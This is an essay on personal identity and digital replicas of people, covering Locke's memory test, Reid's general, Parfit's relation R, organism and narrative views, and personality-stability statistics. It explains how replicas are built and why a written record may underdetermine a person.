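# Whether a person is more than their written and recorded traces: identity, personality change over decades, and digital simulation

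## The question and the terms it needs

A digital replica is software that responds as one particular person would. Developers build it from the person's record, meaning everything the person leaves that others can read, hear or analyse, including writings, messages, recordings, survey answers and behavioural data. Researchers usually call a replica a digital twin when they build it from someone's survey or interview answers and test it on that person's other answers. The subject draws on philosophy, where people have long argued about what makes someone one and the same person over time, and on psychology, where a few long studies have followed the same people from youth into old age.

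Imagine, as a fictional case, a writer aged 45 who has kept twenty years of essays, messages and recordings. A developer uses them to build a replica that answers readers' questions in the writer's manner. Real cases come close. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes a replica of its lead author, then 29, built from 434,085 messages that he and 2,949 other people had exchanged between 2013 and 2024. He had sent only 38.9% of them, so most of what might be called his record came from other people.

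### How developers build a replica

A language model is a program that has learned, from a vast amount of text, to predict which words come next. To make it answer as the writer would, a developer can put text by or about the writer into the prompt, the text the model receives with each request. The developer can also train the model further on the writer's own words. This further training, usually called fine-tuning, changes the model itself.

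Wellyanto and colleagues used the prompt and added a search step before it. Their system cut the archive into segments of 500 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and, for each reply, fetched the 50 segments closest in meaning to the conversation so far. The prompt, about 31,000 tokens long, contained these segments along with the author's scores on a personality test, notes on his style, and a 2,400-word autobiography he had written in an hour. The model therefore worked from only a small part of the archive for each reply. Because the search ignored dates, a message from 2013 could appear beside one from 2024.

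For the other route, Karpus and Strasser (2025), in *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, describe a replica of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Strasser and several colleagues made it, with Dennett's consent, by training OpenAI's GPT-3 further on his writings. *Language-Based Digital Twins for Elderly Cognitive Assistance* (2026) applies the same method to speech by fine-tuning a small OpenAI model on transcripts marked for timing, so that the model can learn a speaker's rhythm as well as wording. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), no set of inputs fully captures a person, so every digital twin loses information by design.

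### Three questions

People often treat three questions as one: whether the record shows what the writer was like, whether the replica behaves as the writer would, and whether the replica is the writer. A yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

The record could be revealing and the replica still poor. A patient biographer might learn things from twenty years of messages that a model misses when it sees fifty segments at a time. A replica could also hold a perfectly human conversation and resemble nobody in particular. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, keeps likeness to a target person apart from general human-likeness for this reason. (Brunet's remaining criterion asks whether a system is an individual at all, with a course of its own and something to lose. That is a different matter from whether it is the writer.)

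Suppose the replica behaves exactly as the writer would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes evidence that someone is a given person from what makes them that person. Its example is fingerprints. A court may rightly convict on matching prints, but the prints don't make someone that person, because a person could survive losing every finger and a stranger could happen to have the same prints. Similarly, if an unsigned essay sounds exactly like the writer, that is a fair reason to think the writer wrote it, at least in a world without replicas, but the resemblance doesn't make whatever produced the essay the writer.

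Whether the replica has any experiences is another question. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) treats surviving in a computer as two questions, whether the result would be conscious and whether it would be him. If it weren't conscious, he thinks there would arguably be nobody there to be him, but a conscious result might still not be him.

### The same person, or someone exactly alike

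The question "Is the replica the writer?" is easiest to understand through identical twins. If the writer has a twin, they are two people, however alike they are. One can be in Lisbon while the other is in Oslo, and one can die while the other lives. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. He would survive if someone killed that twin, but if someone killed him instead, he would be dead, even if the twin's survival might be some consolation to him.

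Philosophers call such twins qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but not numerically identical, meaning one and the same thing. The replica is in the twin's position at best. Even if no friend could tell it from the writer, the likeness alone would not make it the writer, though something else might. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person could survive a move into a computer, but says he is not certain.

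A thing can also change its qualities and still be the same thing. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines painting a white billiard ball red. The ball is no longer like it was, but it is still the same ball. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* (2005) describes change in general this way, as one thing having different properties at different times. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) gives a human example, a woman of fifty whose social roles are quite different from those she had at ten. Observers might judge without hesitation that she is the same person.

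Ordinary speech blurs the two senses of "same". Parfit thinks the sentence "Since her accident, she is no longer the same person" uses both. It means that one and the same woman now has a different character, which assumes she existed before the accident, since otherwise nobody would have changed. Karpus and Strasser, however, think "I am now a different person from the one I was ten years ago" can state a plain fact, because they take a person's continued existence to be a matter of degree.

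On the more common reading, though, the writer at 25 and the writer at 45 are one person. A critic might reject the replica because it is too cheerful and defends a view of marriage that the writer gave up at 35. The writer at 25 would fail the same test, possibly by a wider margin, yet nobody concludes that the 25-year-old was somebody else. So the replica's unlikeness to the writer does not by itself disqualify it, though if the twin example is sound, it would need more than likeness to qualify.

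One obvious way to separate the two cases is by how the later version came about, since the amount of resemblance can't separate them. The writer at 45 developed from the writer at 25 in one living body, keeping most memories and intentions from each year to the next, while the replica was made from files. Philosophers disagree about how much this matters, and their disagreement concerns two relations. Psychological connectedness is the number and strength of direct links, such as memories, beliefs and intentions, between a person at two times. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

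The question about behaviour is about resemblance, which can be judged against how much the writer has changed. We can compare the difference between the replica and the writer at 45 with the difference between the writer at 45 and the writer at 25. Brunet wants tests to work roughly like this, comparing a clone with repeated measurements of the original over the same period, never with a single reference answer.

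A record that covers twenty years includes opinions the writer has since abandoned, so it is unclear which version of the writer the replica should match. *Synthetic Personalities* treats long records as an advantage because repeated answers show a model how one person varies over time. But long records could presumably also produce a replica that averages the person across several ages, particularly if the software ignores dates.

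### Measuring how far someone has moved

Comparing distances takes a measure, and the one psychologists use most is the personality trait. Damian, Spengler and colleagues (2019), in *Sixteen Going on Sixty-Six*, define traits as relatively enduring, automatic patterns of thoughts, feelings and behaviours that stay fairly consistent across situations. The commonest scheme is the Big Five:

- openness: curiosity and interest in new things
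- conscientiousness: diligence, order and responsibility
- extraversion: sociability
- agreeableness: warmth and concern for others
- neuroticism: a tendency towards worry and unstable moods

People usually get their trait scores by rating themselves on a questionnaire. In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, the lead author answered 120 items on a five-point scale, 24 for each trait, in about twenty minutes. Five scores don't describe a whole person, because personality also includes motives, values and the stories people tell about their lives (Bleidorn, Hopwood and colleagues, 2021, *Personality Trait Stability and Change*). But researchers can give the same questionnaire to the same people decades apart, which is hard to do with a life story.

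Here are five invented people, the writer among them, with invented scores from 0 to 100 on two of the traits.

| Person | Conscientiousness at 25 | Conscientiousness at 45 | Extraversion at 25 | Extraversion at 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Ben | 45 | 55 | 45 | 40 |
| The writer | 50 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Dora | 55 | 65 | 55 | 45 |
| Emil | 60 | 70 | 60 | 55 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 50 | 50 |

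Everyone's conscientiousness score rises by ten points, so their ranking stays the same. The average extraversion score doesn't change, but the ranking changes completely, with the writer moving from third to first and Emil dropping from first to second.

Mean-level change is the change in the group's average, so it is ten points for conscientiousness and zero for extraversion. Researchers often divide it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread, to compare tests with different scales. Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at the two times. It is high when people keep their places relative to one another. The meta-analysis *Personality Stability and Change*, which pools longitudinal studies, reports the two separately. Its analysis of rank-order stability covers 178,503 people.

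A correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to 1. At 1, the people who stood above the average the first time stand above it in exact proportion the second time. At 0, the first score gives no help in predicting the second (in a straight-line way, at least), and below 0 the high scorers tend to become the low scorers. With *x* for the first score, *y* for the second and bars for the averages, the formula is

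$$r = \frac{\sum (x-\bar{x})(y-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum (x-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum (y-\bar{y})^2}}$$

For extraversion, Ana started 10 below the average and ended exactly on it, which contributes −10 × 0 = 0. Ben contributes −5 × −10 = 50, the writer 0, Dora −25 and Emil 50. The sum is 75, the bottom of the fraction is 250, and *r* is 0.3. For conscientiousness the same steps give 250 / 250 = 1. W. W. Norton's *Personality Development*, a textbook chapter, makes the point with three children who each gain 20 points in agreeableness while the correlation stays perfect. (The name "rank-order" is a little loose. If everyone kept their place but gained different amounts, *r* would usually fall slightly short of 1.)

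In the writer's row, both traits rise by ten points, yet the correlation shows no change for conscientiousness and the average shows none for extraversion. Both measures describe groups, so Damian and colleagues also count how many individuals changed by more than test error could explain. Anyone who wants to know how far one particular writer has moved needs that kind of figure too.

The table also shows how a replica can look accurate without capturing anyone. A program that guessed 50 for everybody's extraversion at 25 would be off by only six points on average, and exactly right for the writer, without using any information about any of them. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tests language models on personality questionnaires, warns that a low average error is not by itself evidence that a model has captured the individual. It also helps to check whether the program's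 guesses rise and fall with people's real scores, which a constant guess cannot do.

All these numbers are also distorted by measurement error, the part of a questionnaire score that comes from mood, a misread item or a careless tick. Someone whose true level is 50 might score 47 this week and 53 a fortnight later. Such errors alter people's rank order even when nobody has changed, which lowers the correlation. Damian and colleagues tested 1,795 Americans in adolescence and again fifty years later, and found an average rank-order stability of .23 before correcting for error and .31 after. The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the test's reliability, meaning how consistent its scores are when people retake it soon afterwards. A reliability of about .74 would account for the gap. The corrected figure is close to the 0.3 in the invented extraversion columns, so those columns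 show roughly how much reshuffling it represents.

Bleidorn and colleagues report that rank-order stability stays below 1 at every age even after researchers allow for measurement error, so some of the change is real. But this error also limits how closely we can expect a replica to match a person's answers, because people asked the same questions two weeks apart do not fully repeat themselves. In Brunet's words, "the original is not exact to itself". A replica that disagrees with the writer on one answer in ten may be doing badly or about as well as the writer would on a second try. Someone has to ask the writer the same questions twice to tell which.

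## What makes someone the same person twenty years later

The writer at 45 has the same birth certificate and some of the same scars as the writer at 25, but perhaps few of the same opinions. Philosophers who study persistence want to know which facts make the two one person, not just which facts are evidence that they are. On most accounts they are one person, but the accounts differ on why, and therefore on how much the writer could have lost over those twenty years and still exist.

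### Locke's memory test and Reid's general

The modern debate starts with a chapter on identity that John Locke added to the second edition of *An essay concerning human understanding* in 1694. Locke distinguishes between a man and a person. A man is an animal of a certain shape, and he remains the same man as long as one continuous life runs through his body, even as its matter changes. A person is a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. Consciousness makes it the same person over time, and the person reaches as far back as this consciousness can extend to past actions and thoughts.

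Locke thought reward and punishment should follow the person. If Socrates awake was never conscious of what Socrates asleep had thought, then for Locke, punishing the waking Socrates for it would be like punishing a man for what his twin did. Similarly, if the writer at 45 has no memory of cheating a friend at 25, then by Locke's account the writer is the same human being who cheated the friend but not the same person.

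That is hard to accept, and not only because it excuses people for what they have forgotten. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that he cannot remember putting on his shirt that morning, though he certainly put it on. Locke's wording allows for some forgetting, because he asks how far consciousness *can* extend, and an old photograph might bring back a lapsed memory. But this does not help with memories that are permanently lost.

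Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher, built an objection on a loss of that kind. His essay of 1785, which modern readers can find in plainer English as Reid (2006), *Memory*, has a story in three stages. A boy gets a beating at school for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he captures an enemy flag in his first battle, and at that time he still remembers the beating. Late in life he becomes a general, who remembers capturing the flag but has completely forgotten the beating. Now apply Locke's rule:

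1. The officer remembers the beating, so he is the same person as the boy.
2. The general remembers capturing the flag, so he is the same person as the officer.
3. If the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, the general is the boy.
4. The general does not remember the beating, so he is not the same person as the boy.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. Step 3 relies only on identity being transitive (if A is B and B is C, then A is C), which any account of identity must accept. Remembering isn't transitive, so identity cannot consist in direct remembering.

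A fairly simple repair keeps memory as the test but drops the requirement of a direct link. The general counts as the same person as the boy if a chain of memories connects them, with each stage remembering something of the stage before. Direct memory is like parenthood and the chain is like ancestry, since my parent's parent is not my parent but my ancestor's ancestor is always my ancestor. The general remembers the officer's battle and the officer remembered the boy's beating, so step 4 no longer follows from the general's forgetting the beating. Parfit's chain runs from each day to the next. On each day of the last twenty years, most adults remembered some of the day before, which is enough to link them to a morning twenty years ago that they cannot now describe.

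Bishop Joseph Butler had raised a different objection, that memory presupposes identity and so cannot explain it. Someone who "remembers" fighting in a battle they never fought is not remembering it. If we can only remember our own experiences, it looks circular to say that remembering an experience makes it ours.

Parfit answers with a wider notion, quasi-memory. A person has an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if they seem to remember it, *someone* had it, and the apparent memory depends on it in the right causal way. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. She then seems to remember lightning striking a bell-tower in Venice, where she has never been. Paul confirms that he saw it. Jane quasi-remembers Paul's experience, and we can establish this without first deciding that Jane is Paul. One borrowed memory doesn't make her Paul, since the chain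 needs a great many overlapping memories every day.

### Connections, chains and relation R

Memory is only one of the links Parfit counts. Another connects an intention to the later act that carries it out, as when the writer decides at 25 to write a book about rivers and finishes it at 31. There is also a link whenever a belief, desire or character trait continues. Psychological connectedness can rest on thousands of these direct connections or on just one.

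Continuity requires every link in the chain to be strong. Parfit counts connectedness as strong when the number of direct connections over a day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person. He doesn't claim the fraction is exact, because connectedness comes in degrees and no sharp line would be plausible.

Reid's problem also applies to strong connectedness. Parfit is strongly connected to himself yesterday, and yesterday he was strongly connected to himself the day before. But he has far fewer connections with himself twenty years ago than people normally have from one day to the next, and he still thinks he is the same person. So if identity consists in anything psychological, it has to be continuity.

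Parfit's full psychological criterion adds two conditions to psychological continuity. The continuity must have the right kind of cause, and it must not branch, meaning that no second person can also be continuous with the original. The second condition matters most for copies. On the narrow version, the right cause is the normal one, which involves the survival of the brain. On the wide version, any reliable cause will do, and on the widest, any cause will.

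An example from Parfit gives the narrow version some support. A climber is knocked unconscious and later hears from a companion what the companion shouted just before the fall. Years afterwards the climber seems to remember the shout. The apparent memory is accurate, but it isn't a real memory because it comes from the companion's report. Much of what a writer seems to remember of 2013 might likewise come from rereading the old messages many times. Under the narrow version, even a radical change of character preserves continuity if it comes from growing older, from experience or from the person's own efforts, but direct tampering with the brain would break that continuity.

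Parfit defends not insisting on the normal cause by analogy with artificial eyes. If a device gave a blind person visual experiences that depended reliably on what was in front of them, we might argue about whether they were really *seeing*, but what they had would be just as good as seeing. In the first printing, he promised to argue that the wide versions were better than the narrow one, but in the corrected reprint he promised only to argue that we need not decide between the three.

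Parfit can leave the question open because he thinks we should care about what he calls relation R, not identity. Relation R is psychological connectedness and/or continuity with the right kind of cause, and he says the right kind "could be any cause". In ordinary lives R and identity nearly always go together, so it is easy to assume that identity is what we care about.

The "and/or" leaves open whether continuity (an overlapping chain of links), connectedness (direct links), or both matter, and the choice becomes important over twenty years. Parfit concludes that both matter. Against the view that only continuity does, he asks us to imagine learning that in two days' time we will remember nothing earlier than tomorrow. Each day would still overlap with the next, so continuity of memory would be intact, but most of us would be appalled. We would also regret ceasing to love the people we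 love now, even if it happened gradually. Parfit says he knows of no argument for ranking the two relations, although he had earlier called connectedness the more important.

More connectedness isn't always better. If hypnosis cured someone of laziness, untidiness, a fear of flying, a smoking habit and the memory of a wretched life, they would lose many connections but might be delighted. Parfit thinks the value of a person's relation to a future self depends both on the degree of connectedness and on whether the person thinks well of that self's features.

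### How much might survive twenty years

Parfit gives no rate at which connections break, but an invented rate shows how the two relations come apart. Suppose that the same share *s* of the writer's existing connections survives each year. After *t* years, the share left is

$$s^t$$

With *s* = 0.97, twenty years leave 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54.

| Share surviving each year | Left after 20 years | Left after 40 years |
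|---|---|---|
| 97% | 54% | 30% |
| 95% | 36% | 13% |
| 60% | less than 0.01% | practically nothing |

The chain is unbroken in every row. Even in the last one, more than half of the connections survive from one year to the next, and almost all survive from one day to the next. This assumes that the writer forms new memories and beliefs about as fast as the old ones go, so that the number carried from each day to the next stays normal. A writer who has kept half of an earlier self and one who has kept nearly nothing are therefore both continuous with that self, but they differ in connectedness. A two-point difference in the yearly survival rate, which nobody would notice from one birthday to the next, becomes 18 points after twenty years.

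If we apply Parfit's threshold of half to the whole twenty years, the writer losing 3% a year is still strongly connected to the 25-year-old at the end, and drops below half in the twenty-third year. The writer losing 5% drops below half in the fourteenth. On Karpus and Strasser's reading of Parfit, when someone's links have weakened enough over ten years, we can treat the earlier and later person as distinct, because few direct links remain, or as the same, because the chain of links is unbroken.

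The assumption of a constant rate is the weakest part of the example. Most of what the writer remembers of yesterday will be gone within weeks, but a native language or love for a sister may last for life. If nine-tenths of the connections never break and 30% of the remaining tenth break each year, 97% still survive the first year, but 90% are left after twenty years instead of 54%. In general, if some connections are more durable than others and each kind fades at its own steady rate, more will survive in the long run than under a single constant rate. A religious conversion or a serious illness could lower the figure by breaking many connections in one year.

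It is also unclear how to count direct links, since a political outlook could be one belief or four hundred. The rank-order stability that Damian and colleagues measured doesn't help, because trait measures cover only one kind of link, and someone could keep their rank in extraversion while replacing most of their memories. But the example doesn't depend on a precise count. If people lose direct links at anything like these rates, a person can have few left to their earlier self without any doubt about whether they are the same person.

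Parfit argues that it can be rational to care less about a distant part of one's future if fewer psychological connections will reach it, whereas the usual view of self-interest requires equal concern for every part. His view gives almost no excuse for neglecting next month, since the links to it are nearly as strong as the links to tomorrow. A 25-year-old would have more excuse for neglecting the person they will be at 65.

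### The Russian who distrusted his older self

Parfit's best-known example of the distance between a person's earlier and later selves is a young nineteenth-century Russian, whom he introduced in *Later selves and moral principles* (1973) and discussed again in *Reasons and Persons*. The Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and of the man asking for her consent as only his corrupted later self.

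She promises. In middle age he asks her to revoke the document, and tells her that he releases her from the promise. Can he?

Normally the person who received a promise can waive it, and Parfit thinks the exceptions don't apply here. If a smoker makes a friend promise to withhold cigarettes, the friend can ignore the later begging because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement. The husband's judgement is clear, and he has simply changed his mind. He foresaw his request when he asked for the promise, but that doesn't stop him from waiving it. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and disregard any later order, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The wife can consistently think she is still bound only if the man in front of her is, in some sense, not the man she promised. Parfit believes she may sincerely have that thought. She loves the young man she married, and it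 may seem to her that doing what her husband asks would betray him.

The same reasoning applies to the person who makes a promise. On Parfit's view, if few connections link me to the earlier self who made a promise, I may be less bound by it. Someone who wants lasting help can ask me to promise it to "you and all your later selves", which works because we can promise to help other people. It is less clear that I can promise on behalf of *my* later selves, because we usually can't commit other people.

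In discussing responsibility, Parfit treats a later self somewhat like an accomplice. His example is a ninety-year-old who deserved his Nobel Peace Prize and who confesses that at twenty he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl. Parfit thinks he may now deserve no punishment. He gives more weight to the man's change of character and, unlike Locke, doesn't rest this on forgetting, since the man plainly remembers. He sees the same idea behind the time limits that many countries put on prosecution. In the 1973 paper, Parfit says that his view of identity supports such claims without entailing them. This seems right, because a court could accept everything about connectedness and still decide that people remain responsible for their crimes all their lives.

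Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, raises several problems for the story. If one self cannot commit another, it is hard to see how the young man can sign away land that only his later self will inherit. Someone could reply that the husband promised nothing and that only his wife is bound, but this doesn't explain what right the young man had to dispose of the land. Beck also notices that the wife has lived through the same twenty years. She may have changed as much as her husband, in which case the woman who made the promise is gone too. (Beck adds that she may no longer be married, since a marriage vow ends with the death of a spouse and her first husband has, by this account, more or less died.)

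Beck's most damaging point is that the husband has lost his socialism but kept many of the young man's memories, habits and affections, and the wife made her promise to the whole man. If connectedness comes in degrees, so should his right to release her from the promise and her obligation to keep it. Nobody knows how to weigh one against the other. Parfit admits that talk of successive selves fits only lives with a sharp break, and that we have to describe smooth change directly in terms of degrees of connectedness. The Russian fears that his ideals will fade. If they fade gradually, there may be no year in which the young man stopped existing, and the wife will have to decide how much of him is left.

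### Living organisms

The organism view, whose best-known defender is Eric Olson, turns Locke's idea of the "same man" into a theory of what we are. It holds that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal's life does. The writer at 45 is the writer at 25 because one organism has been breathing, digesting and repairing itself the whole time. This differs from the view that a person goes where enough of the brain goes, since the brain is only one of the animal's organs.

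Olson's main argument starts with the human animal sitting in the writer's chair. It has a healthy brain, so presumably it thinks. If the writer is something else, such as a chain of psychological states, then two thinkers in the chair have the same thoughts, and the writer cannot tell which one "I" refers to. It is much simpler to say that the writer *is* the animal. This view also fits the ordinary belief that each of us was once an embryo, even though no chain of memories or intentions reaches back that far.

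Transplants pose a difficulty for the organism view. Suppose surgeons move the writer's cerebrum, the upper part of the brain that supports memory and thought, into another body. The patient who wakes up remembers writing the book about rivers and wants to get on with the next one. The original body keeps breathing on life support but has no thoughts. Most people feel that the writer has moved. The organism view implies that the writer has stayed behind, because the original body is still the living animal.

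Olson can answer that our reaction shows whom we care about, and that Parfit has already separated this from the question of identity. I think this reply is reasonable, but it has a drawback. If the writer can survive the loss of everything we value about them, then the organism view gives a clear answer about identity by making the answer less interesting.

### Life stories

Marya Schechtman bases her narrative account of identity on the practices that depend on it, such as holding people responsible, expecting a reward for work already done, and fearing future pain. These practices concern whole lives, and she doubts that we can explain them by comparing a person at two moments and counting what matches. She argues that people become persons by understanding their experiences as parts of one continuing story, and that an action belongs to someone when it has a place in that person's story.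 The story needn't be written down, but it has to make sense and mostly fit the facts.

A life story can include the reasons a person changed, which a count of connections misses. The writer may share almost no opinions with their 25-year-old self and still say, "I believed that because of how my parents lived, and I stopped when my own marriage ended." That explanation makes the change part of the writer's story. A smaller change that the writer could not explain might be more disturbing. An older person can also give a year a place in the story, as the year of the bad job, even if they cannot remember a single day of it.

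Floridi (2011), in *The Informational Nature of Personal Identity*, describes the self of the narrative approach as a social or autobiographical artefact, and objects that this presupposes an agent who already has the skills to make one. A defender could reply that a human being tells the story and becomes a person by telling it, but what makes that human being the same over time still needs an explanation, and the organism view offers one. The narrative account also has trouble with infants and with adults whose dementia has left them unable to follow their own story. It seems to me better at explaining what makes an action part of someone's life than at explaining whether the person still exists.

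Floridi thinks that "Is this the same person?" has no answer until we know why someone is asking. Saul, who minded the cloaks at a stoning, and Paul the apostle are the same person for some purposes and not for others. If every plank of a ship has been replaced, the tax office will still bill its owner, but a collector who wants the original planks will not pay the original price. For a publisher with an old contract, the writer at 45 is clearly the person who signed it, but for an editor who wants the views in the early essays defended in public, the writer may not be the same person. This view is sensible for many uses of the word "same", but someone who expects to be in pain tomorrow doesn't seem to be choosing a purpose when asking whether they will be the one to feel it.

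### A further fact

The third rival comes from that last thought. Reid held that memory gives us evidence about our past without making us who we are, and that identity is simple, meaning that we cannot explain it in terms of anything else (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity*). He also objected to psychological theories on the grounds that personal identity has no degrees, according to Speaks's *Thomas Reid on personal identity* (2006). Richard Swinburne defends a modern version, on which being the same person is a further fact beyond any continuity of body or mind. Swinburne thinks this fact involves a soul, but others accept the further fact without believing in a soul.

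The best argument that identity is more than the connections between a person at different times starts from pain. If someone is going to hurt a person tomorrow, it seems that either I will feel it or I won't. I could be connected to that person to any degree, but "it will be 36% me who feels it" doesn't seem to describe anything. So the connections aren't what makes that person me. Parfit (1982), in *Personal Identity and Rationality*, agrees that most of us are inclined to think like this, and that we could be right only if identity does not just consist in the continuities.

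Parfit thinks the belief is false. He compares people with clubs. If a club stops meeting and some of its members start one with the same name and rules years later, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club unless a rule settles the matter, even if we know everything that happened. He thinks some questions about whether a future person would be me are like this, which is very hard to believe about oneself even if it is easy to accept about clubs.

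Parfit objects that nothing in experience supports the further fact. Locke and Kant both noticed that a series of souls could pass memories from one to the next. If the writer's soul had been replaced every night for twenty years, each new one would wake up with all the memories and feel that it had always been there. Parfit doesn't call the idea meaningless, and he describes the kind of evidence that would support it, though none has been found. In his example, a Japanese woman seems to remember life as a Celtic warrior and says where the warrior buried a bracelet. Archaeologists then dig it up from undisturbed ground, and most other people turn out to have similar memories that can be confirmed.

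Swinburne argues that if survival were only a matter of these continuities, we ought to be indifferent to whether we live or die, since continuity has no value in itself. Parfit thinks this claim is defensible, but he thinks the same of the milder view that relation R does give us a reason to care specially about our own futures. He admits that he has found no argument that refutes either view.

The organism view and the further-fact view disagree about most things, but both allow a person to survive a complete change of character. Suppose that severe brain damage overnight left the writer with none of the previous day's memories, beliefs, tastes or intentions. On Parfit's psychological criterion, someone new would wake up, because fewer than half of the normal connections would survive the night and the chain would break. On the organism view, the writer would wake up, terribly changed,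 because the same animal would still be alive, whatever it believed or loved. On the further-fact view, the writer might well wake up too. Identity doesn't consist in character on this view, so losing one's character cannot by itself end the person, though it would remove most of the evidence that the person had survived.

When the same losses come slowly, Parfit's criterion gives the same answer as the organism view. The writer could lose every one of those memories, beliefs and tastes between 25 and 45, a few each week, and still be the same person, because enough of the writer's psychology would have carried over from each day to the next.

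## How much of a person a record can hold

A record can outlast its author's memory. By 45, a writer has forgotten most of what happened at 25, but an essay from that year still has every word. It is harder to settle whether the essay holds enough to show who the writer was, and people were arguing about that long before anyone could build a replica of a person.

### A text that cannot answer

In the *Phaedrus*, Plato has Socrates tell a story about the Egyptian god Theuth, who invents writing and presents it to King Thamus as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that people who trust writing will stop exercising their own memories, and that writing can only remind them of things. Socrates then compares writing with painting. Painted figures look alive but stay silent when someone questions them, and written words, in Harold North Fowler's translation of 1914, "always say only one and the same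 thing". If a reader misunderstands or abuses a text, only its author can defend it. (Socrates wrote nothing himself, so what survives of him is other people's record.)

Suppose a reader of the writer's old essay on marriage wants to know whether its argument covers couples who never wanted children. If the essay doesn't mention them, rereading it won't help, though the writer could have answered in a sentence. A replica will answer any question, which seems to remove Plato's complaint that a text can't. But if the record doesn't settle what the writer would have said, the model has to fill the gap with something else, probably what people in general tend to say. The reader can't tell when this happens, whereas they could see that the essay didn't address the question.

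### The author on the page

In Jorge Luis Borges's short piece "Borges and I" (1960), the narrator describes the famous author Borges as somebody else. He gets news of him by mail, and recognises himself less in Borges's books than in many other people's. Hackett (2017), in *Funes, Digitized*, points out that once the piece is on paper, the narrator's voice belongs to the author too. The complaint that the man is missing from the books is now in one of them. According to Zubizarreta, in *"Borges and I," A Narrative Sleight of Hand*, most readers take the piece as a confession and pay little attention to it as a narrative. If it is a story, it is much weaker evidence of how Borges felt.

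Hackett thinks many people now have a version of this problem, because Facebook, Twitter and a blog each add another written self with its own purpose and audience. People also behave differently at work and at home, but they can usually drop those manners. A developer who pools the writer's essays, posts and messages to a sister has several manners to choose from, and the record doesn't show which to use with a stranger.

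People also leave things out. Turchin (2018) notes in *Digital Immortality*, a guide to recording oneself so that a future AI can reconstruct the person, that people don't post what is illegal, compromising or embarrassing. They also follow fashions, such as photographing their meals, which makes their posts less individual. These gaps aren't random, so collecting more of the same material won't necessarily fill them. Someone who avoids mentioning a debt, for example, may well leave it out however many messages are collected.

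Even a large archive covers little of a person's day. The archive in *Who are you?* includes about 169,000 messages that the paper's lead author sent over twelve years, or roughly 40 a day. Most people could read 40 short messages aloud in a few minutes. His thoughts during the rest of the day are missing unless he wrote them down elsewhere.

A complete record would have a different fault, because it would not show what its subject had forgotten, and people work out who they are partly by forgetting. Hackett also discusses Borges's story about Ireneo Funes, who remembers every detail of everything he has perceived. Funes can't see why one word should cover a dog seen from two angles, and he has no use for a life story because his whole life is always available to him. Floridi has a related worry that recorded memories tend to leave living people less free to redefine themselves.

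### Different minds behind the same words

Suppose a record consists of the numbers 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25. Turchin uses this example, and the obvious guess is that they are squares, so that 36 comes next. But the formula

$$x^2 + (x-1)(x-2)(x-3)(x-4)(x-5)$$

gives the same five numbers and then 156. Philosophers call this underdetermination: the evidence fits more than one account of what produced it. A longer list would rule out this formula, but somebody could always write another. We normally choose the simplest account that fits, which works well for squares.

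A person's writing doesn't always show why they wrote it. Two writers might publish the same essay against rent control, one from conviction and the other to please an editor, and readers couldn't tell the difference until the editor left and the second writer no longer had a reason to hold that position. A private letter might reveal it sooner. Turchin doesn't expect any record to be enough to reconstruct a person's brain, and hopes instead to reproduce what the person would do. He estimates that a person's speech and movement over a lifetime come to about 2 terabytes (a kilobyte a second for seventy years), while a description of the brain's connections would take about 10,000 terabytes, or 5,000 times as much.

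The philosopher Ned Block described a more extreme case in 1981, in which two sources could give the same answers to every question and still differ in whether they think. His target is the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone asks. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine that works like this:

1. Programmers consider every conversation that two people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so there are finitely many conversations, though the number is enormous.
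2. They keep only the conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that start with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B.
4. The judge types C. The machine finds the conversations that start with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

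An hour with the machine and an hour with Aunt Bertha could produce the same transcript, but the machine never works anything out. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun beforehand. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that intelligence therefore depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

Nobody could build the full version. Block takes an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words and supposes, quite arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. With 100 sentences in an hour, that gives

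$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. That is fair, but it limits how much the argument tells us about real archives. Someone with twenty years of letters from an aunt can rule out the look-up machine because it couldn't exist. Replicas make the doubt less remote, since a language model can write a passable letter from an aunt by a process that is presumably quite unlike hers.

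Block admits he hasn't shown that his machine could duplicate a real person's responses, though he thinks the programmers could rely on a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, a close enough study of its behaviour might expose the machine. A hidden difference that never affects an answer matters a good deal to someone who wants to know whether a replica thinks, but not to someone who only wants it to answer as the writer would.

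### Otto's notebook

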